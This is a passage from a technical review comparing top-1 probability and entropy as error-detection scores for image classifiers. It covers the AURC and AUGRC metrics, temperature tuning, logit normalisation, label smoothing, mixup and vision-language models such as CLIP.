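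With vision transformers, even the CIFAR-100 difference almost disappeared. Both scores had an AURC of 14.2 on ordinary images. Entropy did slightly better on corrupted images (68.6 vs. 69.0) and on unseen TinyImageNet classes (254 vs. 255). The transformer classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 73% for one of the convolutional networks. More accurate networks usually make more confident predictions, which limits how much the two scores can differ.

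### How heavily to count confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because a single error is a large share of the accepted predictions when the system accepts only a few. Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including rejected ones, and averages the result over all thresholds. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 0.0075 to AURC, almost eleven times as much as the 0.0007 added by an error in 500th place. The same errors add 0.0010 and 0.0005 to AUGRC, so the first counts only twice as much.

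AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

AUGRC is the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. It is the sum of two terms, one for pairs in which the second prediction is right and one for pairs in which both are wrong. When entropy and top-1 probability rank the same classifier's predictions, accuracy is fixed, so the score with the higher AUROC always has the lower (better) AUGRC, though it can have the worse AURC.

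Traub and colleagues found this kind of disagreement on CIFAR-10 when they compared the entropy of averaged dropout runs with DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to reserve some probability for declining to answer. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and a better AUROC, but a worse AURC because it assigned very high confidence to a handful of its 446 errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset. In the full benchmark, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of the 13 methods on five of the six datasets.

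AURC's weighting still suits a system that accepts only its most confident predictions, because confident errors do the most harm in such a system. If the intended coverage is known, the error rate at that coverage is more informative than either AURC or AUGRC. Traub and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a finished application at its chosen threshold and using AUGRC for general comparisons between methods.

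### The gap on CIFAR-100

The large differences on CIFAR-100 come partly from comparing different networks. Jaeger and colleagues used validation results to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the network with dropout. Elsewhere in their paper, they report an AURC of 77.4 for top-1 probability on a CIFAR-100 network, almost the same as the 77.0 for entropy. The published 70.2 for top-1 probability therefore probably comes from a different network than entropy's 77.0.

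Two other sets of results avoid this problem. The first uses scores averaged over dropout runs, which always need a network trained with dropout, so the training method was fixed. In the second, Traub and colleagues chose the training method by AUGRC and selected networks without dropout for both scores on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives top-1 probability first and entropy second, with AUGRC also multiplied by 1,000.

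| CIFAR-100 test images | AURC, training chosen per score | AURC, dropout runs | AUGRC, both without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 and 77.0 | 67.0 and 72.4 | 54.6 and 56.4 |
| Corrupted | 289 and 308 | 269 and 273 | 187 and 188 |
| With unseen TinyImageNet classes | 321 and 289 | 318 and 306 | 203 and 202 |

Most of the difference on corrupted images and unseen classes disappears in the fairer comparisons, but top-1 probability still leads on ordinary images. At an accuracy of about 75%, the AUGRC difference of 1.8 corresponds to roughly one percentage point of AUROC. The change of measure may also partly explain why the difference shrinks in the last column, but not in the dropout column, which also uses AURC.

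The remaining differences are consistent with Chow's rule. Top-1 probability is better at finding misclassified familiar images, the task the rule covers. Entropy is slightly better at finding images from unseen classes, where the rule's assumptions fail.

### Expected entropy and mutual information as error scores

If the entropy split worked as intended, its expected entropy part should find errors on ordinary images better than its mutual information part, and mutual information should do better on unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested both parts with dropout runs of their convolutional networks and found only the first of these results. The figures are AURCs.

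| Training set | Test images | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | Ordinary | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | With house numbers | 429 | 453 |
| CIFAR-10 | With TinyImageNet classes | 196 | 212 |
| CIFAR-100 | With house numbers | 544 | 535 |
| CIFAR-100 | With TinyImageNet classes | 308 | 302 |
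| Wildlife cameras | With unseen animal classes | 175 | 218 |

Mutual information was better on unseen classes only for some of the networks trained on CIFAR-100. For the wildlife cameras, it was slightly better on ordinary images and much worse on unseen animals, the opposite of what theory predicts. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that these scores don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. They also found that no entropy-based score was generally better than top-1 probability averaged over the same dropout runs.

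Dropout runs tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, and the benchmark did not include deep ensembles, so these results are weaker evidence against mutual information computed from ensembles.

### Rounding errors

A very confident network can produce a top-1 probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the highest logit exceeds the rest by more than about 17. Predictions with leads of 18 and 25 then have the same top-1 probability, although the second is far more confident. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits with 16 bits to save disk space and the ranking of predictions became much worse. They then found that 32 bits were also too few for some networks.

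The effect was largest for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, which classified 98.8% of the images correctly:

| Precision | Predictions with rounding errors | AUROC of top-1 probability | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 92% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32 bits | 82% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64 bits | 2% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

On the ImageNet groups, going from 64 to 32 bits lowered the transformer's AUROC from 94.4% to 88.9%. The convolutional networks were less confident, and their AUROC barely fell. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 93.7% at both precisions.

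This rounding should affect entropy much less, because entropy's formula also uses the small probabilities of the other classes. If only one other class is plausible, a lead of 18 gives that class a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a lead of 25 gives it about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A 32-bit number can represent either value, so the entropies still differ when both top-1 probabilities are stored as 1. Entropy could therefore do better than top-1 probability in a 32-bit comparison on a very accurate network purely because of rounding.

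The main benchmark used 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding does not explain the near-tie for transformers. To avoid rounding errors, Jaeger and colleagues recommend either using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax. Another option is to compute the predicted chance of error by adding the probabilities of all classes except the top one, which keeps digits that would be lost by subtracting the top probability from 1.

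### Benchmarks since 2024

The near-tie has mostly held in later work. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They scored ensembles both by entropy and by the average of the networks' top-1 probabilities. The average top-1 probability ranked first, ahead of entropy, at every coverage tested from 70% to 99%. However, the top 8 to 14 methods, depending on the coverage, were statistically indistinguishable.

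The top-1 probability of a single network was the second-best method overall. For datasets with more than two classes, Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. At 70% coverage, this ratio was 0.117 for the ensemble and 0.127 for the single network. The worst method, Franc and colleagues' model for predicting the classifier's loss, had a ratio of about 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so declining the images with the highest predicted loss did not help.

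Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested many scores with AURC and AUGRC. They used convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four datasets of small photographs, and grouped scores with statistically indistinguishable results. Simple scores computed from class probabilities did best at detecting misclassified images for both types of network. On unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network and on how different the images were from the training data.

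Two papers from late 2026 allow a direct comparison. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) froze the weights of convolutional networks and transformers pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. For corrupted images, they used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish, and averaged over 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for finding errors.

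| Source | Networks | Test images | Top-1 probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalita and Singh | Convolutional, fixed weights | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| Kalita and Singh | Convolutional, fixed weights | STL-10 photographs | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Kalita and Singh | Convolutional, fixed weights | Outdoor scenes | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Kalita and Singh | Convolutional, fixed weights | Retinal scans | 77.8% | 78.2% |
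| Kalita and Singh | Transformers, fixed weights | Average of the same four datasets | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Kalita and Singh | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| Gogulapati | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 92.33% |

In Kalita and Singh's tests, top-1 probability did better than entropy by about one percentage point on the three sets of ordinary photographs, and entropy was slightly ahead on retinal scans and corrupted images. Calibration may explain the difference. The fixed-weight convolutional networks were well calibrated on CIFAR-10 and the outdoor scenes, with expected calibration errors below 0.02, and Chow's rule supports using top-1 probability when the probabilities are accurate. On the retinal scans, the calibration errors were between 0.11 and 0.14, partly because the mix of diseases differed between the training and test images. Corruption, especially noise,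 also made networks overconfident. This explanation rests on only a few datasets, and Kalita and Singh did not test it.

For Gogulapati's classifier, choosing between entropy and top-1 probability made no practical difference. The rank correlation between the two scores rounds to 1.000. Accepting the most confident half of the 10,000 test images let through 8 errors with either score. Accepting 90% let through 283 errors with top-1 probability and 281 with entropy. Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times and found a 95% interval for the AUROC difference of −0.002 to 0.067 percentage points, which includes zero. The interval reflects only variation from the choice of test images, since there was a single training run.

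The two scores also perform almost equally when a user needs a guaranteed error rate. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that would keep the error rate on accepted images below 5% with high confidence, provided that future images resemble the labelled ones. The threshold on top-1 probability accepted 84.80% of the test images, and the threshold on entropy accepted 84.82%. The number of labelled images mattered far more than the choice of score, since both thresholds accepted only about 71% when chosen with 250 labelled images.

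Combining the two scores adds little, because they contain nearly the same information. A logistic regression on both raised Gogulapati's AUROC to 92.35%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Mucsányi and colleagues used more elaborate methods and also found neither score consistently better.

### Errors that both scores miss

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call top-1 probability the standard way to predict failures, but they note that some changes in a network's internal features don't affect it, because the final layer reduces those features to one logit per class. Entropy has much the same weakness, since a change that leaves all the logits the same affects neither score, however unusual the features are.

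Adding information from the features doesn't always help. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. This distance had an AUROC of only 82.2%, and adding it to a combination of top-1 probability and entropy lowered the AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. Among the most confident half of the predictions, errors rose from 8 to 34. Shin and Kim suggest that failures of this kind occur because top-1 probability already reflects how well the features separate the classes. They instead use the part of the features outside the main directions of variation, and compare it with that of other images in the predicted class.

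Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh used six mild changes, including a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, and combined the stability of the predicted class with that of its probability. On unaltered images, the combined score was worse than both simple scores. For the fixed-weight convolutional networks, its average AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for top-1 probability and 87.0% for entropy. It also took seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

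They trace this to the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. A small change to an image can switch the predicted class only if it moves the logits far enough to overcome the margin. Among images with similar margins, the logits moved about as far for right predictions as for wrong ones, and the size of the movement separated the two with an AUROC of 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Whether the prediction switched therefore depended mostly on the margin, which is available from the original run.

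Stability was more useful when noise had made the network overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The AUROC for detecting errors was 75.3% using the margin and 87.8% using the prediction's response to blur. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

The stability checks are harder to use in a working system because someone has to decide how much weight to give them. When Kalita and Singh added them to ordinary confidence scores and fitted the weights on labelled examples of the same noise, AUROC rose by 13 percentage points. The gain was 6.7 points when they fitted the weights on other kinds of noise, and 0.9 when they used only clean images. A user would therefore need labelled examples of similar noise in advance.

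Deliberate attacks can make top-1 probability worse than chance at finding errors. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel in CIFAR-10 images by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, choosing changes that would cause errors. On a mix of clean and attacked images, top-1 probability found errors with an AUROC of 32%, so wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than right ones. The stability score reached 87%. Entropy doesn't help, because such attacks also lower it.

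An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it. When Kalita and Singh designed attacks that also kept the prediction stable under the six changes, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. But with alterations of up to 4 brightness levels, only 6% of these attacks changed the predicted class, compared with 98% of attacks designed without regard to the check. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks of this kind.

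## How training and rescaling change the comparison

Dividing every logit by the same constant, called the temperature, never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher top-1 probability or the lower entropy. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. With two classes, the order of the images stays the same because both scores depend only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, a comparison of entropy and top-1 probability depends partly on the scale of the logits, which varies with how the network was trained.

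Practitioners usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images, which improves calibration. Cattelan and Silva (2023, revised 2024) instead chose the temperature that ranked errors best.

### Tuning 84 published classifiers

One study compared confidence scores on 84 published ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier and score, it used 5,000 labelled images to try temperatures from 0.01 to 3 and kept the one with the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It then tested the score on another 45,000 images and averaged the results over ten random splits.

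AURC depends on a classifier's accuracy as well as its ranking, and excess AURC only partly corrects for this. Cattelan and Silva therefore divided excess AURC by the value it would have under a random ranking:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect ranking)

The error rate is included because it is the expected AURC of a random ranking. Whatever the classifier's accuracy, a perfect ranking has a normalised AURC of 0 and a random one has an expected value of 1. In the earlier example with four predictions, the AURC was 1/3, a perfect ranking's AURC would have been 5/24 and the error rate was 1/2, so the normalised AURC is 3/7, or about 0.43.

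The table gives normalised AURC for two of the networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate but was the worst at ranking errors in Galil and colleagues' tests. VGG16 is an older, less accurate network.

| Network | Score | Original logits | Temperature tuned for log loss | Temperature tuned for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Top-1 probability | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 |
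| VGG16 | Top-1 probability | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | Entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 |

With the original logits, top-1 probability outperformed entropy on both networks, by a wide margin on EfficientNet-V2-XL. Tuning the temperature for AURC removed almost all of the difference. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, it also more than halved the normalised AURC of both scores, so the choice of temperature mattered more than the choice of score. On VGG16, tuning only raised entropy's performance to that of top-1 probability, which was already about as good as any score tested.

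The pattern for untuned scores holds more widely. Entropy did not beat top-1 probability by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 networks.

One exception is the AUROC on EfficientNet-V2-XL, which was only 68% for tuned entropy, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between splits, but 86% for tuned top-1 probability. Rounding may be the cause. At a very low temperature, a computer can store many entropies as exactly zero, and the AURC and AUROC calculations may treat those ties differently. The two scores agreed on both measures when Cattelan and Silva normalised the logits, a method described below.

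### Why a low temperature helps

Some networks give too much probability to classes that have almost no chance of being right. Each of these classes gets very little, but ImageNet has a thousand classes and the total can be large. Suppose a network outputs these logits for two images:

- Image A has one logit of 7 and 999 logits of 0.
- Image B has one logit of 9, one of 8 and 998 of 0.

For image A, no other class has a probability close to that of the predicted class, but for image B one does. The table gives the top-1 probability and entropy (in nats) for both images at two temperatures.

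| Image | Top-1 probability, temperature 1 | Entropy, temperature 1 | Top-1 probability, temperature 0.5 | Entropy, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 3.98 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

At temperature 1, both scores rank image B as safer than image A. The 999 unlikely classes of image A hold 48% of the probability and contribute 3.65 of its 3.98 nats of entropy. Halving the temperature doubles the logits, which makes the leading class 1.2 million times as probable as each unlikely class, up from about 1,100 times. The unlikely classes then have almost no effect, and both scores rank A as safer.

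This is an improvement only if the small probabilities are misleading. If image A really had a 48% chance of belonging to one of the other 999 classes, the original ranking would be correct.

The example also shows why entropy starts further behind and then catches up. Top-1 probability falls with the total probability of the unlikely classes, but entropy also rises with the number of classes that share it. As the temperature approaches zero, only the two highest logits matter:

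p₁ ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits and T is the temperature. The problem now effectively has two classes, so entropy and top-1 probability always rank images identically, by the margin z₁ − z₂, which is 7 for image A and 1 for image B.

The margin needs no tuning. On EfficientNet-V2-XL its normalised AURC was 0.194, as good as either tuned score, but on VGG16 it was 0.205, worse than untuned top-1 probability. The probabilities of the third and later classes evidently contain useful information in some networks and mostly noise in others, so a user needs labelled images to find out which kind they have.

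### Normalising the logits

A single temperature applies to every image. Cattelan and Silva got better results by dividing each image's logits by a measure of their own size. They first subtract the mean logit, then divide by the p-norm:

‖z‖ₚ = (|z₁|ᵖ + … + |z_K|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The confidence score is the highest logit after this division. It needs no softmax or temperature, because doubling all the logits of an image leaves it unchanged. The only number to tune is p, and they found that trying whole numbers from 0 to 10 was enough.

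A large p reduces the influence of small logits. Suppose the unlikely classes in images A and B have logits of 1 or −1, in about equal numbers, instead of 0. With p = 2, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.27, because the squares of the small logits sum to about 1,000, far more than 7² or 9². With p = 5, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.91, so A ranks as safer.

Cattelan and Silva measured how much each method lowered normalised AURC on all 84 networks, relative to untuned top-1 probability. They counted gains of 0.01 or less as zero, because a user can go back to untuned top-1 probability if tuning doesn't help. The table gives the average gains.

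| Score | Tuned on 5,000 images | Tuned on 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability, tuned temperature | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Entropy, tuned temperature | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Top-1 probability, normalised logits | 0.068 | 0.058 |
| Entropy, normalised logits | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Highest normalised logit | 0.069 | 0.067 |

Entropy and top-1 probability are again almost equal with plenty of labelled images, but entropy is slightly better with only 500. Among the three scores that use normalised logits, the highest normalised logit loses the least, because it has only one number to tune. The choice of p matters a great deal, since fixing it at 2 for every network reduced the highest normalised logit's gain to 0.015.

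The average gain was not spread evenly across the networks. Tuning gave a gain above 0.01 on 58 of the 84, and all the best methods helped the same ones. On the other 26, no method clearly beat plain top-1 probability. After tuning, a network's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so most cases where a more accurate classifier was worse at flagging its own errors disappeared.

The gains also carried over to images unlike those used for tuning. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 58.9% accurate on moderately corrupted ones. To reach 80.8% on the corrupted photographs by rejecting doubtful ones, it could accept 52% of them when confidence was measured by top-1 probability, 56% with a tuned temperature and 59% with the highest normalised logit.

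### Label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva found that tuning improved the networks that spread their probabilities more evenly. They had expected overconfident networks to benefit most, but networks that gave many predictions a top-1 probability near 1 usually ranked their errors well. They suspected that the difference came from label smoothing and mixup, two training techniques that use softened labels.

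Label smoothing moves a small share α of each training label from the correct class to all classes equally. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.9001 instead of 1, and the target for every other class is 0.0001 instead of 0. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, and many ImageNet networks use it, including EfficientNet-V2.

The published networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of label smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing, α. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the network had to answer on every image, but it made the ranking of errors worse, increasingly so as α rose. If a user required an error rate of 1% on accepted images, the smoothed networks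 could accept almost none.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar kinds of images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest top-1 probability. The table shows a ResNet-50's errors among these 9,088 predictions.

| α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
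| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing harmed error detection in much the same way whether they used top-1 probability, entropy or a score based on the Gini index, so switching scores does not solve the problem. Top-1 probability was marginally the best of the three.

It is not obvious why smoothing should change the ranking at all. A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would have lower top-1 probabilities, but in the same order. Xia and colleagues' explanation concerns images that the network has not fitted well. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds the following term to the derivative of the loss with respect to the highest logit:

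α(q − 1/K)

Label smoothing with strength α adds α(q − 1/K) to the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the highest logit, where q is the true probability that the predicted class is right and K is the number of classes. Training moves logits against the derivative, so a larger term pushes the highest logit down harder. Suppose two images have the same top-1 probability, but the prediction is 90% likely to be right for one and 50% likely for the other. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the terms are about 0.09 and 0.05. Smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence more on the prediction that is more likely to be right.

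Among predictions with similar top-1 probabilities, the wrong ones had higher top logits than the right ones in networks trained with smoothing. In networks trained without smoothing, the top logits of the two groups were about the same.

This difference explains why normalisation helps. Suppose one image has leading logits of 4 and 2, and another has leading logits of 8 and 6. If we ignore the other classes, both have a top-1 probability of 0.88, because both gaps are 2. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 0.99 and 0.96, so the image with the higher logits is ranked as more likely to be an error. That ranking is usually correct in a smoothed network. The size of the top logit adds no information in an unsmoothed network, and normalisation made little difference there in Xia and colleagues' tests.

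They consider Cattelan and Silva's account incomplete for a related reason. Underconfidence alone can't harm a ranking if it affects right and wrong predictions equally, so an explanation has to identify something that affects them differently. The account based on unlikely classes explains how the ranking can go wrong, but not which training method causes it.

### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Xia and colleagues did not test mixup, so its effect on ranking has no comparable explanation yet.

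Some results come from Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023). *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* sets each score's threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, then reports the percentage of wrong predictions also accepted, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for mixup.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Errors accepted, top-1 probability | Errors accepted, tuned Gini index |
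|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 and 95.1 | 32.7 and 54.1 | 21.5 and 24.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 and 96.1 | 25.8 and 60.1 | 14.3 and 26.8 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 73.8 and 77.5 | 45.1 and 48.7 | 41.5 and 37.7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 79.0 and 78.1 | 42.9 and 53.5 | 34.9 and 37.5 |

With top-1 probability, more errors went undetected after mixup training in all four cases, although mixup improved accuracy in three. Tuning the Gini index made this increase much smaller in three cases and reversed it in the fourth. The top-1 probability results with mixup on CIFAR-10 varied by more than 10 percentage points between repetitions, so their exact values are uncertain.

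*OpenMix* (2023) also compared mixup with ordinary training by plotting accuracy against the share of predictions rejected. The two curves cross, so which network is better depends on how many predictions the system may reject.

Normalising the logits during training also made top-1 probability worse at detecting errors in all four of Dadalto and colleagues' comparisons. Cattelan and Silva's method instead changes only the score of an already trained network.

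### Calibrating is not the same as ranking

A temperature chosen for calibration can work poorly for finding errors. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, tuning for log loss cut the expected calibration error of top-1 probability from 0.131 to 0.030, but lowered normalised AURC by only 0.037 on average. Tuning for AURC lowered normalised AURC by 0.058 and left the calibration error at 0.104. The choice of tuning target mattered more for entropy, whose average gain was 0.016 when they tuned for log loss and 0.059 when they tuned for AURC.

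Calibration can make the ranking worse. On VGG16, it increased entropy's normalised AURC from 0.197 to 0.206. A likely reason is that the network was slightly overconfident, so calibration raised the temperature and gave the unlikely classes more weight.

A user who needs both accurate probabilities and a good ranking can use two temperatures, one for the probabilities shown to people and one for the score that decides which predictions to accept. Both are applied to the same logits, so the network doesn't have to run again.

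### Learning which confusions matter

Entropy ignores which classes share the probability. A network that gives 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog has the same entropy as one that gives 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to truck, even if it often mistakes dogs for cats and almost never mistakes trucks for cats. Dadalto and colleagues object to this, and also point out that an error can have low entropy if the network is overconfident. They propose a score called relative uncertainty, which learns from the network's past errors:

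s = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ measures how strongly probability shared between classes i and j suggests an error, and dᵢᵢ is always zero. If every other weight is 1, s is the Gini index. To learn the weights, the method averages pᵢpⱼ separately over known errors and known correct predictions. It multiplies the error average by λ and the correct-prediction average by 1 − λ, then subtracts the second result from the first. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of the two groups. Finally, the method replaces negative differences with zero and rescales all the weights together.

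Suppose the weight is 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck. The cat-and-dog prediction scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.48, and the cat-and-truck prediction scores 0.096. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.67 nats and a top-1 probability of 0.6, so Dadalto and colleagues' objection applies equally to top-1 probability.

The learned score only partly solves the problem of overconfident errors. Since dᵢᵢ is zero, s is also zero whenever one class has all the probability, whatever the weights. The score can flag a confident error only if the network gives a little probability to a class that it often confuses with the predicted one.

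The table shows the percentage of errors accepted for networks with ordinary training. The tuned scores use a tuned temperature and a small, deliberately chosen change to the input image.

| Network and dataset | Top-1, untuned | Top-1, tuned | Gini index, tuned | Relative uncertainty, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
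| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

Relative uncertainty was best or tied for best in all four cases, but much of its advantage over plain top-1 probability comes from tuning. Its lead over the tuned Gini index was at most 3.2 percentage points. With mixup training, it was much worse than the Gini index on one network, much better on another and equal on two. Dadalto and colleagues report that the methods had similar AUROCs, so the differences are specific to the strict threshold in the table. Their main tables do not include entropy.

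In a test on ImageNet with a badly calibrated ResNet-50, the Gini index accepted 76.0% of errors, while relative uncertainty, a learned score, accepted 51.7%. Calibrating the network with a single temperature changed these figures to 55.4% and 53.0%. This rescaling removed most of the learned score's lead, even though it used no information about which classes the network confuses. Calibration improved the ranking here, unlike on VGG16.

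### Recent large classifiers

Training also affects how well top-1 probability flags errors in newer networks. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with the same design and pretraining but different fine-tuning. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, top-1 probability found errors with an AUROC of 87.8% for one version and 86.5% for the other. On shifted images, adding their feature-based score improved error detection by 0.42 percentage points for the weaker version and 0.08 for the stronger one.

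The AUROC in the main comparison is an average over 77 sets of shifted images, including corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong.

| Network | Top-1 probability | Gini index | Generalised entropy | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 85.1% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 82.9% | 80.3% | 78.5% |

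Generalised entropy, which other researchers designed to detect unfamiliar images, gives even more weight to small probabilities than ordinary entropy does. It did clearly worse here, while the Gini index, which largely ignores small probabilities, nearly matched top-1 probability. This fits the explanation based on unlikely classes, although the comparison did not include ordinary entropy.

Vision-language models such as CLIP compute their logits by comparing an image with text. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The model measures the similarity between the photograph and each text, divides each similarity by a temperature and applies the softmax. The user doesn't have to train the model on those classes.

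The temperature is therefore part of the classifier from the start. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the text for dog and 0.25 to the text for seaplane, a temperature of 0.01 gives logits of 28 and 25 and a top-1 probability of 0.95. A temperature of 0.02 would lower that probability to 0.82. With many classes, the temperature can also change how images rank, for the same reason as in ordinary classifiers.

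Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, tested confidence scores for CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on 17 datasets. Some of the scores, including entropy, came from research on unfamiliar images, and top-1 probability often did better than the more sophisticated ones. The temperature was fixed at 0.01, so the results don't show how entropy would compare if the temperature were tuned. Their own method combines top-1 probability with the photograph's similarity to an average of 16 labelled images of the predicted class. This can catch errors that the text comparison misses, since two classes may be easier to tell apart from images than from their names.

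*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that existing methods struggled to beat CLIP's top-1 probability, which worked well when the model was accurate but deteriorated when accuracy was low. Closely related classes are particularly difficult. For example, CLIP classified an American Eskimo dog as a Siberian husky with high top-1 probability. *ViLU* trains a separate network to predict such errors from the image and the texts for all the candidate classes. *FailSAE* (2026) also trains a separate predictor, which uses CLIP's internal features and distinguishes ordinary errors from those caused by unfamiliar images or deliberate attacks.

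Some methods for CLIP also use entropy to choose among many random crops of a photograph. They keep the crops with the lowest entropy and average their predictions. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) describes how this can fail. A crop that covers 8% of the photograph and shows only background can get a confident prediction, so the method may keep it instead of a crop that contains the object. Choosing crops by top-1 probability could fail in the same way, because it too uses only the class probabilities. The paper's remedy is to combine each crop's rank by entropy with its rank by area, which is already known from the cropping step.

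## Which score notices unfamiliar images

A network should have high epistemic uncertainty about images unlike its training data. Nobody can measure the true epistemic uncertainty of a photograph, so researchers often judge epistemic estimates by out-of-distribution detection, which means mixing familiar images with images from elsewhere and checking how well a score separates them. However, Wizgall and colleagues' tests on tabular data showed that this approach can rank methods wrongly.

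A score that is better at noticing unfamiliar images can be worse at finding errors. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, replaced top-1 probability with the predictive entropy of 30 dropout runs on 11 ImageNet networks. The change improved detection of classes that the networks had never seen, but it lowered the AUROC for finding errors on every network, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

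### The case against a single softmax

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues that the softmax output of a single ordinary network does not reliably indicate epistemic uncertainty. Entropy can be high because an image is unfamiliar or because it is familiar but ambiguous. It can also be low on an unfamiliar image, because training only controls the output on images like those in the training set. Networks that agree on those images can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

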